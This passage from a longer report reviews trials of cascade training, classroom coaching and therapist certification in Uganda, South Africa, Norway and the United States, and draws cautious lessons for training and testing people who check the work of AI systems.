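The main objection to reading this as a trial of cascade training is that Mango Tree changed not only who trained the teachers but also how often anyone visited them and whether they had slates and clocks. The course also stopped being residential, and the parent meetings seem to have ended. Any of these changes could have caused part of the gap, and Kerwin and Thornton acknowledge that they cannot separate the effects.

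Pupils in the cheaper version wrote in the air while others wrote on slates, which is the most obvious rival explanation for the writing results but a less obvious one for the reading results. Even for reading, the effect of the cascade is hard to isolate, because removing the expert trainers also removed their three visits each term. Even if a tutor had taught the course perfectly, teachers would still have received less than half as much feedback. The South African trial in the next section separates coaching from the rest of a course much more cleanly.

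These results therefore should not be used in the retention model as the share of skill retained after one handover. The cheaper version had about 20% of the full version's effect on reading, but that figure also reflects the missing visits and materials. The researchers also did not test how well the tutors had learned the method. The tutors may have misunderstood it, understood it but been unable to teach it, or taught it well to teachers who then had too little help in using it.

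The comparison is still useful to anyone deciding whether to pay for cascade training. In *Making the Grade*, their slides on the same trial, Thornton and Kerwin describe the cheaper version as "modified to resemble implementation at scale". Organisations that choose a cascade to save money will often cut visits and equipment too, and the trial measured the combined effect of all those savings.

### The larger trial

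In 2014 the researchers added 90 schools under looser entry conditions, bringing the trial to 128. The programme reached first-year classes that year, second-year classes in 2015 and third-year classes in 2016, so a child who moved up on time had three years of it. In *Reading for Life*, Buhl-Wiggers, Kerwin and colleagues (2024) followed the pupils who started in 2014 and tested many of them again about five years after the programme ended.

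| Reading in Leblango | Full version | Cheaper version | Cheaper as share of full |
|---|---|---|---|
| First trial, after one year | +0.64 SD | +0.13 SD | 20% |
| Larger trial, after three years | +1.23 SD | +0.71 SD | 58% |
| Larger trial, five years after the end | +0.71 SD | +0.38 SD | 53% |

After three years, the cheaper version had a large effect. Pupils without the programme read about 5 words a minute, those in the cheaper version about 13 and those in the full version about 18. About 41% of pupils without the programme could not read a single word, compared with 14% in the cheaper version and 3% in the full one. English reading also improved, by 0.28 SD in the cheaper version and 0.52 SD in the full one.

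This result undermines the idea that only simple content can pass through the cascade. The larger trial tested reading by having pupils read a passage aloud and answer questions about it. In 2013 the cheaper version had produced almost no gains in these skills, but given three years, its pupils improved a great deal at both. The published follow-up covers reading and mathematics but not writing, so it is unclear whether the early loss in story writing lasted.

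Why the cheaper version did so much better is unclear. The dip could be part of the reason, but individual teachers recovering from it over three years is probably not the explanation. Mango Tree generally stopped training and visiting teachers once the programme had moved on to the next grade, so most would have had only one year of support. But the tutors delivered the programme year after year and may have got better at it. Pupils also had three years to build on what they learned, and the larger trial included different schools and used a narrower reading test, so the two sets of results are not strictly comparable.

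The experts' advantage was 0.51 SD in the first trial and 0.52 SD after three years of the second. Five years later it was 0.33 SD and no longer statistically significant. This is weak evidence that the cheaper version had caught up, because the follow-up included fewer pupils and schools, and the estimate is so imprecise that the true gap could be zero or larger than at the end of the programme. Both versions had lost a little under half of their effect on Leblango reading, so the cheaper one was about as far behind in relative terms as before. Only the full version clearly helped children progress through school on time.

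The ranking on value for money reversed again. If the yearly costs from 2013 still applied, three years of the cheaper version cost about $21 per pupil and the full version about $60, so the cheaper version would have produced about 60% more reading gain per dollar. On these figures, a ministry with a fixed budget and many children who can't read could reasonably choose the cascade, even though each child would learn less.

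*Reading for Life* compares only the two complete versions, but separate tests of the materials could still show how much the slates mattered. The *Literacy laboratory project* page of the International Growth Centre, a funder of the research, lists slates, wall clocks and feedback among the inputs that the researchers would randomise. The AEA RCT Registry's entry, *Evaluating the Effect of the Northern Uganda Literacy Project on Literacy*, gives the trial an end date of December 2027.

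### What an AI course might lose

The safest inference for AI oversight comes from the first year, when the cascade passed on simple content better than complex skill. A rule such as "open the source and compare every figure" is like letter names, because a trainer can state it in a sentence and see at once whether a learner follows it. Noticing that a fluent summary draws a conclusion its source does not support is more like writing a story. A cascade that passed on the rule but not the judgement would produce overseers who catch wrong figures but approve misleading summaries, and they would still score well on a test that contained only wrong figures.

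We cannot tell from the Ugandan trials how much of the judgement a cascade would preserve. The trials measured children's literacy, which depends on much more than their teachers' skill, and an effect of 0.13 or 0.71 SD cannot be converted into a hit rate. Leblango has the same 25 letters every year, but lessons about one AI model's weak points can go out of date within months, so a cascade that took three years to pass them on would be far too slow.

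If overseers have an initial dip like the one Kerwin and Thornton suspect, the timing of tests matters too. Someone who used to read every report in full might switch to a new checking procedure and at first miss errors that the old habit would have caught. An employer who tested overseers only in the first week could therefore reject a good course, but without any tests the employer would not know that they needed more coaching. Testing them again after a month or two, alongside colleagues who have not yet taken the course, would show whether the dip had passed.

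Average scores could also hide uneven gains among trainees. Buhl-Wiggers and colleagues (2018) found that the full programme widened the differences between teachers. In untreated schools, pupils of a teacher one SD more effective than average scored at least 0.03 SD higher. In schools with the full programme, the figure was 0.20 SD, which suggests that the better teachers gained the most from training. Age, experience and education did not predict which teachers were effective. If AI courses work the same way, an office's average hit rate could rise while its weakest overseers barely improve, and their employer would have to test every overseer individually because CVs would not show who the weakest were.

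## South African schools with and without classroom coaches

A trial in South Africa gave two groups of teachers the same lesson plans and materials but varied how they learned to use them, whereas the Ugandan trial changed trainers, visits and materials together. One group of South African teachers attended central training sessions, and the other had coaches who visited their classrooms. *How to Improve Teaching Practice?* (Cilliers, Fleisch and colleagues, 2018) reports that after two years, pupils whose teachers attended central training were 0.12 SD ahead of pupils in comparison schools in reading, and pupils whose teachers had coaches were 0.24 SD ahead.

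### Two ways to spend the same hours

The trial took place in 180 state primary schools in North West province, most of them rural and poor, where children first learn to read in Setswana. The researchers randomly assigned 50 schools to central training, 50 to coaching and 80 to a comparison group. They tested 3,539 pupils at the start of first grade and retested 2,951 of them at the end of the second year.

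Teachers in both programmes received scripted daily lesson plans, graded reading booklets, flash cards and posters. Central training consisted of two two-day sessions a year, with about one facilitator for every seven teachers. In the coaching programme, three specialist coaches each covered 16 or 17 schools, where they watched lessons, gave feedback and demonstrated techniques. The median teacher received ten visits in a year. The coaches also held short meetings each term and occasional afternoon workshops.

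The coaches also helped deliver the central training, and contact time was similar in the two programmes, so differences in trainers' expertise or contact time cannot easily explain the results.

| | Central training | Coaching |
|---|---|---|
| Contact time per teacher per year | about 34 hours | about 37 hours |
| Cost per pupil per year | $31 | $43 |
| Reading overall | +0.12 SD | +0.24 SD* |
| Reading, without mixed-grade classes | +0.18 SD* | +0.29 SD* |
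| Reading gain per $100 of yearly cost | 0.39 SD | 0.57 SD |

The asterisks again mark statistically significant results. Coaching clearly did better than no programme, but its lead over central training is less certain. If the two worked equally well, a gap this large would appear about 18% of the time.

The timing and pattern of the gains make coaching's lead more believable. After one year the programmes were almost level, at 0.13 and 0.14 SD. The gap opened in the second year, when lessons moved on from sounds and letters to reading text. Both programmes improved pupils' awareness of the sounds in words by about the same amount. But pupils in comparison schools answered about 1.2 of four comprehension questions correctly, compared with 1.3 for those with centrally trained teachers and 1.5 for those with coached teachers. As in Uganda, the cheaper programme did relatively well on the easier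 skills.

### What teachers did differently

Observers watched lessons in 60 of the schools. They paid particular attention to group-guided reading, in which a teacher listens to a few pupils read and corrects them while keeping the rest of the class busy. This method is much harder than having everyone chant a text together.

Pupils read aloud in groups in 44% of the lessons observed in comparison schools. Coaching raised that share by 38 percentage points and central training by only 6. Teachers in both programmes had the same graded booklets, but an average of 4.6 more pupils per lesson read them in coached classes than in comparison classes, while central training raised the number by 1.7. However, a broader index of group-guided reading in these lessons rose almost equally in both programmes.

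Judging the two programmes by completed exercises would have given a different ranking. In the exercise books that teachers provided, pupils of centrally trained teachers had completed exercises on about 17 more days than pupils in comparison schools, while pupils of coached teachers had done so on only about 5 more days. But pupils in classes that completed more exercises did not read better. An employer who judges AI overseers by how many cases they have processed could similarly mistake the amount of work for skill.

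Neither programme, with or without coaches, had a detectable effect in the largest classes, where teachers complained that group-guided reading was too difficult. A heavy quota could similarly limit the effect of coaching on AI overseers.

The trial suggests that, with the same materials and similar hours, feedback on real work is more effective than another day in a training room. But a coach who watches lessons every month also makes it harder for teachers to skip them, and the trial cannot separate the effect of the feedback from that of the monitoring. The central trainers also made 157 follow-up visits to encourage schools to continue, which made the two approaches slightly less distinct.

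In both programmes, specialists worked with the teachers directly rather than through a multi-tier cascade, so the results cannot show how much skill is lost between tiers. They are relevant to what the last tier should receive, which in many cascades is a short course and a set of materials.

### How much the materials could do alone

No schools in the trial received the materials without training or coaching. Cilliers and colleagues acknowledge that the lesson plans might have worked as well without the central sessions, or that training and coaching might have achieved nothing without the plans.

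Having graded booklets in the classroom was not enough to get pupils to read them. In comparison schools, 96% of teachers had at least some of the booklets, but observers saw almost no pupils reading them.

A follow-up in 2018, a year after the programmes ended, offers a better clue. In *The sustainability of early education interventions*, Cilliers, Fleisch and colleagues (2019) looked at teachers who worked in the programme schools but had missed the training or coaching, often because they had changed school or grade. Almost all of them used the lesson plans, and they knew more about teaching phonics than similar teachers in comparison schools, but there was no sign that they taught differently. Colleagues may have shown them what to do, so this is not a clean test of the materials alone. Still, it suggests that overseers given only a good manual might consult it and learn from it without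 catching more errors.

Among teachers who had taken part, knowledge also lasted better than practice. Both groups still did better than comparison teachers on a question about phonics, but only the coached teachers were still significantly more likely to do teaching activities as often as the curriculum required. The distinction between knowledge and practice also mattered in *A Meta-Analysis of the Experimental Evidence Linking Mathematics and Science Professional Development*, which combined 46 experiments. According to a summary by NCTQ, an American organisation that studies teacher quality, better results for pupils were associated with improvements in classroom teaching but not with gains in teachers' knowledge alone.

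The follow-up results for pupils were less favourable to coaching. Pupils who had started in 2015 were now 0.20 SD ahead with central training and 0.25 SD ahead with coaching, so the centrally trained group had nearly caught up. The next year's pupils, whose teachers no longer had any support, were ahead by 0.11 and 0.17 SD, and neither lead was significant at the 5% level. Cilliers and colleagues concluded that the two programmes were by then about equally good value. Coaching's more durable effect on teaching is a reason to prefer it, but not an overwhelming one.

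### Coaching by phone and tablet

A large employer would probably want to coach remotely, since one coach could then reach far more people. The same research group tested remote coaching between 2017 and 2019 in 180 schools in another province, Mpumalanga, where teachers were introducing English as a second language. *Can Virtual Replace In-person Coaching?* (Cilliers, Fleisch and colleagues, 2021) compared 50 schools with visiting coaches, 50 with a remote coach and 80 with neither.

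Teachers in both programmes attended training each term and received the same lesson content. In one, coaches visited each teacher about 14 times in 2019. Each coach covered 32 teachers, according to the World Bank. In the other, a single remote coach served all the teachers, calling each about ten times that year and sending weekly messages. These teachers had their lesson plans on a tablet instead of on paper.

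| Compared with schools that had neither | Visiting coach | Remote coach |
|---|---|---|
| Spoken English, after one year | +0.55 SD | +0.52 SD |
| Spoken English, after three years | +0.31 SD | +0.12 SD |
| English reading, after three years | +0.13 SD | −0.05 SD |
| Home-language reading, after three years | −0.05 SD | −0.19 SD |
| Cost per pupil per year | $66 | $52 |

After the first year, remote coaching looked like a bargain, and a blog post from the Center for Global Development, a research institute, called the result "exciting news for virtual coaching". Two years later, visiting coaches had a significant lead in both spoken English and reading. The remote programme had no detectable effect on English reading and had made home-language reading worse, probably partly because its teachers spent about 18 minutes less a week on home-language lessons. A one-year trial that tested only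 spoken English would have missed these results.

Nearly every teacher opened the lesson plans on the tablet, so technology does not seem to have been the obstacle. The remote coach's main handicap was that she could not watch lessons. She depended on what teachers told her and on photos and videos they submitted to small competitions. Only 23% of teachers entered every competition. Teachers with visiting coaches were more likely to name the coach as someone who checked their progress.

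Spending on coaches' pay, travel and communication fell from $33 to $11 per pupil, but tablets, software and an extra day of training offset part of that saving, so the total cost fell by only about a fifth.

Remote coaching may suit AI overseers better than teachers. Much of an overseer's work happens on a screen, so a coach in another city could see the same AI output, source documents and decision as the overseer. That would remove the worst handicap remote coaches had in the South African trial, though an overseer could still find it easier to ignore a distant coach than one in the same office. This is an inference from how the two jobs work and would need its own test.

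### Smaller effects in larger programmes

It is fairly easy to recruit and supervise three coaches, but not hundreds. *The Effect of Teacher Coaching on Instruction and Achievement* (Kraft, Blazar and Hogan, 2018) combined 60 studies from the United States and other developed countries. In programmes with at least 100 teachers, coaching had smaller effects on pupils' test scores and on teaching as rated by outside observers.

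| Size of programme | Effect on teaching | Effect on test scores |
|---|---|---|
| All programmes | 0.49 SD | 0.18 SD |
| Fewer than 100 teachers | 0.63 SD | 0.28 SD |
| 100 teachers or more | 0.34 SD | 0.10 SD |

Some of the difference may come from publication bias, since small studies with disappointing results are less likely to be published. But Kraft and colleagues think the difference is too large for that to explain all of it. Small programmes often work with volunteers and a few carefully chosen coaches. Large ones have to find many more coaches, who vary in skill, and persuade teachers who did not volunteer. In Florida, a statewide programme with more than 2,300 reading coaches raised reading scores by an average of no more than 0.03 SD.

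More hours of coaching were not associated with larger effects, which suggests that quality matters more than quantity. In one literacy programme, organisers made coaching cheaper by holding it less often, using trained research assistants as coaches and sending written feedback. It had no effect. Government programmes often save money in similar ways. Popova, Evans and colleagues examined 139 large government-funded programmes in 14 countries and found that these programmes offered fewer chances to practise and less follow-up than programmes known to work.

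A broader 2025 synthesis by Visscher, Dmoshinskaia and colleagues, *(When) do teacher professional development interventions improve student Achievement?*, also found modest effects. It combined 128 studies of all kinds of teacher training, leaving out very small or short ones. The average effect on test scores was 0.09 SD, but the effects of most comparable programmes would probably fall between −0.15 and 0.32 SD. Effects tended to be larger where programmes combined several of four features: coaching, written performance standards, cooperation between teachers, and teachers monitoring their own progress. This part of the analysis was exploratory and did not test coaching separately. Neither the number of training hours nor whether the programme's developers did the training made a detectable difference.

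At 32 people per coach, an employer with 10,000 AI overseers would need more than 300 coaches. Those coaches would need training too, probably through a cascade, so the coaching could suffer from the same losses it is meant to correct.

### What a coach of AI overseers would need

A reading coach can hear whether a child has misread a word and see whether the teacher corrects it. Errors are harder to detect for a coach watching an overseer approve an AI-written report. If the report contains a plausible falsehood, the coach may miss it too and praise the overseer for careful work. A coach who doesn't know the right answer can judge whether the overseer followed the procedure, but not whether the overseer is competent.

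The coach would therefore need cases whose right answers are already known. Experts could create them by independently checking past outputs against the evidence. Employers could also use cases that later events had settled, but these may be a biased sample. For example, successful appeals would reveal benefit claims that were wrongly refused, but few people appeal against a payment they should not have received.

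Reviewing a sample of an overseer's recent work would not give a coach enough errors to discuss. In the earlier example, the overseer accepted 875 outputs, of which 20 were wrong. A random sample of 50 accepted outputs would contain only about one missed error, and the coach could spend hours checking the sample. A prepared set could include many more errors among the correct outputs.

The coach would also have to know how the overseer reached each decision. One overseer may miss a wrong figure because they never opened the source, and would need a better checking habit. Another may notice the discrepancy but assume the AI is right, and would need practice acting on their own evidence. Asking overseers to explain each decision before they learn whether it was right would help the coach tell these problems apart.

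Known answers would also help keep the coaches accurate. A coach several tiers from the experts could use the experts' cases to check against the original standard, as the retention model requires. The experts would also have to explain their answers, and replace old cases when the AI system changed. Coaches should take the same test before they teach anyone.

Employers may want to use the results to decide whom to promote or dismiss. Kraft and colleagues warn that combining coaching with evaluation can damage trust, because people become less willing to admit weaknesses. An overseer who fears for their job has good reason to hide the doubtful cases that a coach most needs to see, so it would be safer for someone other than the coach to run the formal assessments.

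## Norway's parent-training therapists across seven generations

A Norwegian programme trained family therapists through a chain of trainers and tested how well they had learned the method. The South African programmes had no such chain, and the researchers in Uganda did not test what their tutors had learned. In Norway, the method's American developers trained the first generation of therapists, and Norwegians trained the next six. Trained raters scored recordings of therapists at work on a nine-point scale. *Scaling up an Empirically Supported Intervention with Long-Term Outcomes* (Askeland, Forgatch and colleagues, 2019) reports an average score of 6.94 in the first generation and 7.03 in the seventh.

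### The programme and its trainers

The therapists use Parent Management Training – Oregon Model, which in Norway treats behaviour problems in children aged 3 to 12 by teaching their parents. Over about 25 one-hour sessions, the therapist helps parents to encourage good behaviour, set limits and solve problems, mostly through role play. Therapists have a manual, but they also have to respond to whatever a family brings up. Their skill therefore depends on judgement, as an AI overseer's does, and is much harder to script than the wartime lessons on training factory workers.

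Two Norwegian ministries began the national programme in 1999. A national centre picked ten of the most qualified first-generation therapists to run it, and this team trained the second generation. *Implementing Evidence-Based Practice on a Large Scale* (Forgatch and Beldavs, 2007) reports that people from the first two generations then certified the third. The team kept choosing the best therapists from each generation as trainers and coaches.

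The national team kept the same members for its first ten years, so a fourth-generation therapist could have learned from someone the Americans had taught. The seven generations are therefore closer to successive year groups than to successive handovers, which makes the programme weaker evidence about long cascades than it first appears.

### Scores in each generation

A rating of 1 to 3 means a session needs work, 4 to 6 means it is acceptable and 7 to 9 means it is good. The last column of the table gives the share of therapists with an advanced education, usually at least six years at university. Most of the others had a three-year degree in a field such as social work, teaching or nursing.

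| Generation (year certified) | Certified / started | Average score | SD | Advanced education |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (2001) | 34 / 40 | 6.94 | 1.04 | 53% |
| 2 (2003) | 79 / 82 | 6.34 | 0.71 | 17% |
| 3 (2006) | 69 / 69 | 6.95 | 0.62 | 10% |
| 4 (2009) | 111 / 121 | 6.89 | 0.56 | 13% |
| 5 (2011) | 73 / 82 | 6.80 | 0.40 | 9% |
| 6 (2015) | 90 / 92 | 6.93 | 0.43 | 13% |
| 7 (2017) | 35 / 35 | 7.03 | 0.41 | 18% |

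Scores fell by 0.6 points at the first handover, from American to Norwegian trainers. Askeland and colleagues call this drop small, but it is about 0.7 SD, larger than the gap between the two Ugandan programmes after a year. The third generation scored as well as the first, and no later generation fell far below that level, although the developers had expected the decline to continue.

Therapists' education does not explain this pattern. The share with advanced education fell sharply in the second generation, along with the scores, but it fell again in the third, when the scores recovered. A more likely reason is that the Norwegian trainers were teaching the method for the first time in the second generation and had experience by the third.

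The spread between therapists also narrowed, from a standard deviation of 1.04 to 0.41. In Uganda, by contrast, the full literacy programme seems to have widened the gap between strong and weak teachers. An employer of AI overseers would much prefer the Norwegian result, because any case may go to the weakest person on the team.

### How the programme trained and tested therapists

Training lasts 18 months and includes 21 days of workshops and 24 days in coaching groups, which meet about once a fortnight. *Is There a Scale-up Penalty?* (Tommeraas and Ogden, 2015) reports that the groups had four members in the early generations. Trainees bring recordings of their own sessions with families, and the group works on them through role play and problem solving. Each trainee must take at least five families through the whole treatment.

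All this takes time away from other work, so agency leaders have to agree in writing that trainees can spend at least 40% of their working hours on training and on treating those families. In the early years, some leaders complained that the coaching took too long, especially where trainees had to travel. The centre responded by recruiting several people from the same area and setting up local groups. It could afford this because it had long-term government funding (Institute of Medicine and National Research Council, *Expanding Programs Internationally*, 2014), which Ismail, the teacher in Andhra Pradesh, did not have.

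To qualify, a trainee submits recordings of four sessions. In two, the therapist introduces a technique to the parents, one for encouragement and one for discipline. In the other two, the therapist helps parents who are having trouble using them. Raters score the therapist's knowledge of the method, session structure, teaching, and handling of the conversation, as well as the family's progress. The average score must be at least 6.0. Forgatch and Beldavs describe raters scoring segments of 10 to 35 minutes.

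The scores measure competence as well as adherence, so a therapist who covered the whole agenda by lecturing the parents would score badly on teaching.

Raters do not score trainees from their own region. If they are unsure whether someone has passed, the rating team discusses the case. If the team cannot agree, its two leaders decide. All the raters are certified therapists with about 40 hours of training in scoring. They must reach an intraclass correlation of at least 0.70, a measure of agreement that would be 1 if all differences in scores came from the sessions rather than the raters. They meet regularly to compare scores, and every year they take an international test set by the developer.

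The yearly test may be the most important safeguard. The Americans trained only the leaders of the Norwegian rating team, who then trained later raters, so the rating standard also passed down a cascade. If each new group of raters had been slightly more generous than the last, scores could have stayed near 7 while the therapists got worse. The developer's test gave raters an outside check, like the comparison with the original standard in the retention model. It might still miss some drift, since some versions of the intraclass correlation are unaffected by a rater's consistent generosity.

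After certification, therapists receive 16 days of coaching over the next two years and at least three days a year after that. In the early generations, therapists had to attend 85% of their coaching groups and submit two to eight recorded sessions a year to keep their certificates. About 64% of all the therapists who ever qualified were still certified and practising when Askeland and colleagues counted them. *Implementing an Evidence-Based Intervention for Children in Europe* (Sigmarsdóttir, Forgatch and colleagues, 2019) contrasts this with a British scheme that trained more than 3,000 professionals in parenting programmes, of whom only 42% ever delivered a session.

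### What the pass mark does to the averages

The table includes only therapists who eventually passed. Askeland and colleagues analysed 1,964 recordings, exactly four for each of the 491 certified therapists, so the averages seem to leave out failed recordings and the 11 people who never passed. Seventy-five trainees failed at least one session. The programme gave them written feedback, extra coaching and up to three chances to resubmit.

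Resubmission alone cannot have raised the averages by much. If each of the 64 trainees who failed a session but later qualified had replaced one recording scored 5.0 with another scored 6.5, the average over all 1,964 recordings would have risen by only about 0.05 points.

A pass mark can also hide a decline in the training. If later trainers taught less well, their trainees might need more coaching, or might record more sessions before they had four good ones to submit, but those who qualified would still have scored at least 6.0. The number of first-time failures in each generation would help show whether this happened, but the study gives only the total. The share of trainees who qualified offers some reassurance, since it was 85% for those trained by the Americans and 95% for those trained by Norwegians.

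The early scores also look odd because, if they followed a bell curve, about 18% of the first generation and 32% of the second would have been below the 6.0 pass mark, compared with about 2% of the fifth. The programme may have applied the pass mark less strictly at first, or the early standard deviations may describe single sessions instead of each therapist's average. If the programme became stricter, that could explain part of the third generation's recovery and much of the narrowing spread.

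The national team also became more selective in its recruitment because some first-generation therapists had refused to follow the quality rules or accept their assigned coach. Later trainees may simply have been better suited to the work.

The pass mark makes the scores a poor measure of how much skill is lost at each handover. But an employer mainly needs to know whether the people doing the job are competent, and for that purpose holding back those who are not yet ready is part of the method rather than a flaw.

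A more serious limitation is that the study includes no scores from after certification. Trainees knew that the scored sessions would decide whether they qualified, and may have prepared for them more carefully than for routine appointments. Askeland and colleagues say that scoring therapists later is too demanding without research funding. The authors also had an interest in the result, since they included the method's developer and staff of the Norwegian centre.

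### Whether higher scores help families

The usual reply to these doubts is that scores on this scale predict family outcomes. Askeland and colleagues cite a Norwegian study of 110 therapists and 242 families in which higher scores predicted greater improvement in parenting, as observed on video before and after treatment. Ogden and Hukkelberg (2014), in *The Relationship Between Common Factors and Program Factors in Parent Management Training*, studied 331 parents and found that higher scores predicted a larger fall in the behaviour problems reported by parents, but not in those reported by teachers. Parents may have overestimated the improvement after months of effort, or the children may have improved at home but not at school.

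Both studies scored sessions during treatment. An employer would want to know whether a certificate predicts later work. Thijssen, Albrecht and colleagues (2017) tested this in the Netherlands in *Treatment Fidelity during Therapist Initial Training is related to Subsequent Effectiveness*, comparing the certification scores of 25 therapists with the progress of 86 families those therapists treated afterwards.

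Therapists' scores were modestly and inconsistently linked to changes in families. Of 108 correlations between the two, 19 were significant, when chance alone would produce about five. Most of the 19 came from the assessments at 18 months and some from those at 6 months, but none came from those at 12 months. The overall score's strongest correlation was −0.32, with the change in parents' stress at 18 months, so therapists' scores accounted for about a tenth of the variation in that change.

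Therapists' scores were more clearly related to dropout, averaging 7.20 for families who completed the treatment and 6.65 for families who dropped out. Both averages are above the pass mark, which Thijssen and colleagues recommend raising. Their study could not include anyone who had failed, which probably made the correlations weaker than they would be across all trainees. But they also note that most of the simple correlations in the earlier Norwegian studies were not significant, and that those studies reached their positive findings through a different kind of analysis.

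If the second generation's 0.6-point drop matters much to families, children treated by its therapists should have improved less. Tommeraas and Ogden found no significant differences in children's improvement between the first three generations, and the small differences that did appear favoured the second and third.

Tommeraas and Ogden also compared 263 children in the national programme with 59 in an earlier trial, most of whom had first-generation therapists. They found no significant loss of effect, whereas cost-benefit studies had assumed that parent training would lose between 25% and 50% of its effect when it expanded. However, in the raw figures, teachers' average ratings of disruptive behaviour fell by 6.6 points in the trial and only 1.3 in the national programme, although the children in the trial had worse problems to begin with.

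The comparison was not randomised, and about a third of the families in the national programme did not complete the final assessment. The second generation may have been good enough for families despite its lower scores, or the scale may partly measure things that make little difference to children. With so few families, the study could also have missed a real difference.

For AI oversight, the equivalent question is whether people who do well on a certification test later catch more errors in their normal work. An employer could find out by having experts recheck a sample of each overseer's decisions some months later, without telling the overseers which ones. If the test scores did not predict the results, the employer would need a better test.

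### Iceland, Denmark and the Netherlands

Three other countries later set up similar programmes, with the same rating scale and pass mark. Sigmarsdóttir and colleagues report the average scores for each generation.

| Generation | Iceland | Denmark | Netherlands |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.3 | 7.6 | 7.4 |
| 2 | 6.5 | 6.9 | 7.0 |
| 3 | 7.1 | 6.9 | 7.2 |
| 4 | 7.1 | 6.9 | 7.4 |
| 5 | 7.3 | 7.2 | – |
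| 6 | 7.2 | 7.1 | – |
| 7 | – | 7.2 | – |
| 8 | – | 7.1 | – |

In Iceland, Denmark and the Netherlands, as in Norway, the second generation scored lower than the first. Only the Dutch drop was statistically significant. Iceland's first generation had two certified therapists and Denmark's had four, so one unusually good therapist could have made the later drop look large. Still, a drop in all four countries suggests that the pattern may not be due to chance.

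The Danish recovery is less complete than the others. Sigmarsdóttir and colleagues date it to the fifth generation, when the average rose to 7.2, but no later group came close to the original 7.6. The four Danes in that first group had the highest average of any generation in the four countries, although Norwegians, not Americans, had trained them. This gives some reason to doubt that the best training has to come from the original experts.

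Training local raters may have helped scores recover. In Iceland and the Netherlands, scores rose while local raters were being trained. Danish scores stayed at 6.9 for three generations and rose only after a team of Danish raters had qualified in 2010. Trainers who have learned to score a session may coach better because they know what a good one looks like. But the new raters might have marked more generously, or the Danish scores might have risen because of extra training from the American developer at about the same time.

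Raters within each country agreed reasonably well, with intraclass correlations of 0.72 in Iceland, 0.81 in the Netherlands and 0.87 in Denmark. Between 82% and 84% of trainees qualified, a smaller share than in Norway. The agencies running these programmes had limited resources, so funding as generous as Norway's may not be essential.

An organisation training AI overseers should probably expect its first home-grown trainers to do worse than the experts. If it tested only the first two tiers, it might abandon a cascade that was about to recover. It could instead have the experts sit in on the second tier's coaching, as the American developers did in Iceland and the Netherlands. It could also keep those overseers away from the riskiest cases until they passed the test.

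### An estimate of the hours for AI overseers

No one has published how much time an equivalent programme for AI overseers would take, so these figures are rough estimates. The Norwegian schedule comes to about 458 hours per therapist over three and a half years, assuming a 7.5-hour working day and excluding time spent treating families. The 40% rule includes that time and amounts to roughly 1,020 hours over the 18 months of training, assuming a full-time year of 1,700 hours.

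Most overseers have a narrower job than a family therapist and might need far less training. The training assumed in the table is a two-day course, two hours of coaching every two weeks for six months, and eight more two-hour sessions over the following two years.

| Hours per person | Norwegian therapist | AI overseer (estimate) |
|---|---|---|
| Initial course | 158 | 15 |
| Coaching before certification | 180 | 26 |
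| Certification test | Recordings of normal work | 15 |
| Coaching in the next two years | 120 | 16 |
| Total | 458 | 72 |

The test would have 180 outputs at five minutes each, half of them wrong, to supply the 90 errors needed for a reasonably precise hit rate. But overseers might search harder when half of the outputs are wrong than they would in normal work. A test with 90 errors at the 5% error rate used earlier would take 150 hours, far more than the rest of the programme. An employer could save some of that time by planting the test cases among overseers' ordinary work, which would also make it harder for overseers to prepare specially for the test.

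Coaches would need about 17 hours per overseer if they taught groups of four before certification and groups of eight afterwards, and spent as long preparing as teaching. Experts would also have to establish the right answers for the test. If two experts each spent half an hour on every output, one version of the test would take 180 hours. Making ten versions to stop colleagues sharing answers would take 1,800 hours.

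Training 1,000 overseers would take about 91,000 hours in total, or 53 people working full-time for a year. Almost 80% of that is the overseers' own time, so cheaper trainers would save relatively little. Copying the full Norwegian schedule would take about 458,000 hours of the overseers' time alone.

The cost of the test would also recur. The Norwegian programme kept its core methods largely unchanged for almost two decades, so raters could judge the seventh generation of therapists by much the same standard as the first. A test for AI overseers would go out of date much sooner, and some qualified overseers would probably need to take the new version.

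## American therapists trained by colleagues or by outside experts

The Norwegian scores suggest that a chain of local trainers can keep producing competent therapists, but they do not show whether the original experts would have trained the same people better. *Training Models for Implementing Evidence-Based Psychological Treatment* (Wilfley, Agras and colleagues, 2020) compared the two kinds of trainer in 24 American college counselling centres. The researchers randomly assigned each centre either an outside expert or one of its own staff whom an expert had coached to teach the others. Therapists trained by a colleague carried out the prescribed steps about as fully as those trained by an expert, and did so more skilfully.

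### The two programmes

The trial ran from October 2012 to December 2017 and enrolled 184 therapists. They were learning interpersonal psychotherapy, which treats depression and eating disorders by working on the patient's relationships with other people.

In the expert's centres, therapists attended a two-day workshop. For up to a year afterwards, they could join a monthly hour-long phone call with its instructor (Raghavan, Fitzsimmons-Craft and colleagues, 2024, *Cost-effectiveness of train-the-trainer versus expert consultation training models*).

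One therapist from each of the other centres attended the same workshop, then treated up to two students at their own centre with the new method while the expert gave feedback. A second workshop covered how to teach colleagues and check the quality of their work. These trainers began teaching only when the expert judged them ready. They then offered their colleagues weekly group meetings and had a monthly call with the expert and the trainers from other centres. All 12 trainers went on to teach, but organisers cannot count on this, as the stalled health courses in the next section show.

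Therapists recorded sessions with students before and after the training. Raters who did not know how each centre had trained its staff scored the recordings.

| | Taught by a colleague | Taught by the expert | Colleague's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adherence score (0 to 1), before and after | 0.03, 0.27 | 0.05, 0.23 | |
| Competence score (0 to 2), before and after | 0.02, 0.21 | 0.04, 0.13 | |
| Gain in adherence | 1.64 SD | 1.34 SD | 0.30 SD |
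| Gain in competence | 1.16 SD | 0.69 SD | 0.47 SD* |
| Gain in knowledge | 0.64 SD | 0.69 SD | none |

The asterisk marks the only significant difference between the groups, a lead in competence that could be anywhere from 0.05 to 0.89 SD. The knowledge test did not show this difference, so a centre that relied on such a test would have concluded that the two programmes were equally good.

The gains are less impressive than they look in SDs. A gain of 0.18 points comes to more than one SD only because therapists' scores varied so little. Even the better group scored only 0.21 for competence on a scale that goes up to 2, though scores may be low partly because no single session would use every technique in the therapy. The trial shows that one group became more competent than the other, but not that either became good at the therapy. Unlike Norway's programme, this one did not hold trainees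 back until they reached a pass mark.

Many therapists also never supplied the recordings needed for the comparison. Raghavan and colleagues count 115 of the 184 in the final analysis. This problem is common, and Martino (2010) notes in *Strategies for Training Counselors in Evidence-Based Treatments* that addiction counsellors are often reluctant to hand over recordings even when the feedback is free. The researchers also checked agreement between raters on only nine recordings. Agreement was 0.72, similar to the figure in Iceland, but with so few recordings the true value could be as low as 0.46.

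### Eighteen months later

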